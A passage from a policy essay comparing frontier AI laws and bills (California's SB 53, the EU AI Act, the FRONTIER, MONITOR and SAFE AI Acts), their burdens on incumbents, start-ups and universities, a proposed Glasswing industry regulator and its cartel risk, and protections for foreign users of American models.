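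The public knows about Anthropic's draft only because Politico obtained a confidential copy. American lobbyists must disclose what they spend and which subjects they raise, but not the legislative text they hand over. If they had to publish that text, critics could compare a company's draft with the eventual law, which would be much better evidence of capture than a spending total. This requirement would not reduce security, although some companies would avoid it by making their suggestions in conversation.

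### What the laws and bills require

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks, and frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general enforces it with civil penalties (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025). No official can use it to stop a model release. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that New York has a similar law and that Illinois will soon also require independent auditors.

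The EU AI Act exempts open-source models below its systemic-risk threshold from some duties. A developer that publishes such a model's weights under a free licence can skip most technical documentation but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Above the threshold, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft, although securing weights that anyone can download makes little sense. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its compute suggests, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable. Mistral Large 4 took a few times 10²⁵ operations to train, by a rough estimate from its chips and training time. Mistral, Europe's best-known open-weight developer, is therefore probably subject to the stricter duties in Europe but below the threshold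 in California.

Three proposals were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and how much a developer must prove:

| Law or proposal | Main duties | Who tests | Power to block |
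|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Publish safety documents, report incidents | The developer | None |
| EU AI Act (in force) | For systemic-risk models: evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents | The developer, with checks by the Commission | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Commerce Department |
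| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | Approval can be refused |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Meet government safety standards, accept liability for some harms | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary |

Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, so its details may have changed. According to Policy Gradients, the July version would have an outside auditor certify that a large developer followed its own safety framework, and a licensed organisation judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. Emergency orders could also apply to models that a company used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Otherwise, an established laboratory could use a blocked model for its own research while a newcomer had nothing to sell.

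The SAFE AI Act would test models before internal use as well. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, which could slow dangerous automated research but would also make it take longer for followers to catch up. The bill's sponsors promise due process and emergency powers limited to serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But the emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would wait 18 months. Until then, officials could halt a model without the standards and evaluators meant to guide them.

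Open-weight developers could easily comply with SB 53, since publishing a safety report doesn't stop them from publishing weights. Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, is a bigger threat to them. An official who approves a closed model by mistake can withdraw the approval, but nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, so a cautious official will refuse open models more often. Just Security proposes one neutral test for every capable model, open or closed, American or Chinese. That test could still favour closed models if officials ignored what was already available. They should assess how much danger a new release adds, and approve any model that is no more dangerous than one people can already download.

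Liability under the SAFE AI Act could be even harder on open-weight developers. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The owner of a closed model can monitor it and switch it off, but an open-weight developer could face claims over copies it has never seen. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open-weight developers. A safe harbour is reasonable if developers have to test their models to qualify, but an unconditional one would remove a good reason to be careful.

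### An incumbent, a start-up and a university

Suppose an incumbent has $50 billion in revenue and sells closed models. All the rules apply to it, and it can easily afford the auditors and lawyers. Its main burden is delay, but it can keep selling last year's model while it waits.

Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue has trained an excellent model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act would not cover the start-up, which is good for competition but bad for safety if the model can write exploits. The EU would presume that the model posed a systemic risk. If the MONITOR Act covered the start-up, it would need approval before its first sale. If it spent $15 million a month, a four-month wait would use up $60 million, which might be all the money it had. Approval rules should therefore give the regulator a deadline, after which the developer may release the model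 unless an official has identified a specific danger.

A university that trains a model the size of Olmo 3 and publishes the weights falls below the American thresholds and the European one for systemic risk. In Europe it would probably still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. It could have more trouble if it adapted a larger model, because the July FRONTIER Act counted the original training run as well as later substantial modifications. A university that spent $10,000 modifying somebody else's 10²⁶ model might therefore have to argue about whether it had become a frontier developer. European guidelines avoid most of this problem by treating someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Revenue tests can also wrongly cover a big research university, which may take in well over $500 million a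 year, nearly all of it from fees, grants and hospitals. A test based on AI spending would be more sensible.

### Turning Glasswing into a regulator

If Congress passes none of these bills, the companies could try to regulate themselves. Andrew Hall (2026), in *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, proposes turning Anthropic's Project Glasswing into an independent body for the whole industry. Hall, who helped design the board that can overrule Meta's content decisions, thinks self-regulation needs independent expert assessors, wide participation, a real penalty for staying out, and backing from regulators, insurers or courts. Cloud companies could impose the penalty by refusing to host uncertified models. The Federal Trade Commission could provide the backing, because it can act against a company that breaks a code it publicly promised to follow.

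Hall warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel, with competitors begging incumbents for licences. The danger is greater than he suggests, because the disadvantages of staying out would also make a cartel effective. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest American clouds, belong to Glasswing and sell their own AI models. If all three turned away an uncertified start-up, it would be in much the same position as Klor's, the shop whose suppliers allegedly stopped dealing with it to please a larger rival. Cartels usually break down when members quietly break ranks, but a member that served the start-up would be violating a safety code, and the FTC might help to punish it.

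One of Hall's precedents is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It is a poor guide to the danger of incumbents shutting out rivals, because most of those utilities had regional monopolies and gained little by doing so. Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods, is a better model because it tests products for competing manufacturers without being run by the largest of them. Hall also wants standard tests that developers can prepare for, which would make it harder to delay a rival.

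His third precedent is FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a version for AI last summer, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities law under a government agency that approves its work. An AI version without a similar law behind it would mostly enforce rules its members had agreed on.

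An industry body could reasonably run tests and share warnings, but a public agency should decide whether a failed test keeps a product off the market. Companies should not vote on whether their competitors' products are certified. A bipartisan bill introduced in July takes a narrower approach, letting developers share information about security threats, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). That would provide much of the benefit of cooperation without authorising anyone to withhold access.

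### Guarantees for foreign users

None of this gives a hospital in Lyon a right to use an American model. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that Glasswing was at first restricted to American participants. After the June executive order, he urged Washington to work with trusted partners in the G7 and to review leading models jointly through the international network of safety institutes. Allies had much less than he recommended. When the government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, it approved only US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners four days later. The executive order gives allied governments no say in who becomes a "trusted partner".

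A worthwhile G7 scheme would let each member nominate organisations that meet common criteria. Those organisations would keep their access during a dispute unless Washington identified a problem with a particular one. This would weaken security only slightly, because the members would already have vetted the users.

Notice periods would help a wider group, because 30 days' warning gives a business time to test another model and move its software. But if the danger is real, an attacker also keeps access for those 30 days. The government could reduce that risk by blocking new accounts immediately and giving notice only to established customers whose identity the developer has checked.

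Contracts can provide refunds, help with moving to another provider and a tested substitute, but they cannot authorise a developer to break the law. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight suspension orders in court, but European customers could still lose service while the case went on. A customer could ask for a copy of the weights, held in its own country and released after a cutoff. That would work technically, but few developers would risk their most valuable asset, and an export control order might forbid the release.

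Joint testing gives allies information rather than access. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, have already assessed Kimi K3 together. If they had also examined the Amazon jailbreak together, Britain could have formed its own view of whether the June order was justified. AISI's staff would need an exemption from any ban on foreign access, since the June order cut them off too.

The US government could break any of these promises by invoking national security. The 2018 export control law exempts decisions made under it from the statute normally used to sue federal agencies, which leaves companies with mainly constitutional claims. Trade treaties offer little protection, because the main one lets a government take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in an emergency, and the United States maintains that each country judges this for itself. A president's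 promises are even weaker. As Kerry recalls, a 2014 presidential directive gave foreigners more protection from American surveillance after the Snowden leaks, but the EU's highest court has twice struck down data-transfer arrangements with the United States, and the current one is also being challenged.

Congress could do better by amending the export control law to require notice, written reasons and prompt review by a judge. Officials would have to follow those requirements unless a later Congress repealed them. The protections would be most useful against orders like the one Anthropic received in June, which the government lifted within three weeks. They would probably fail in a serious conflict between the United States and the customer's country, and then only a model already running on the customer's own hardware would keep working.
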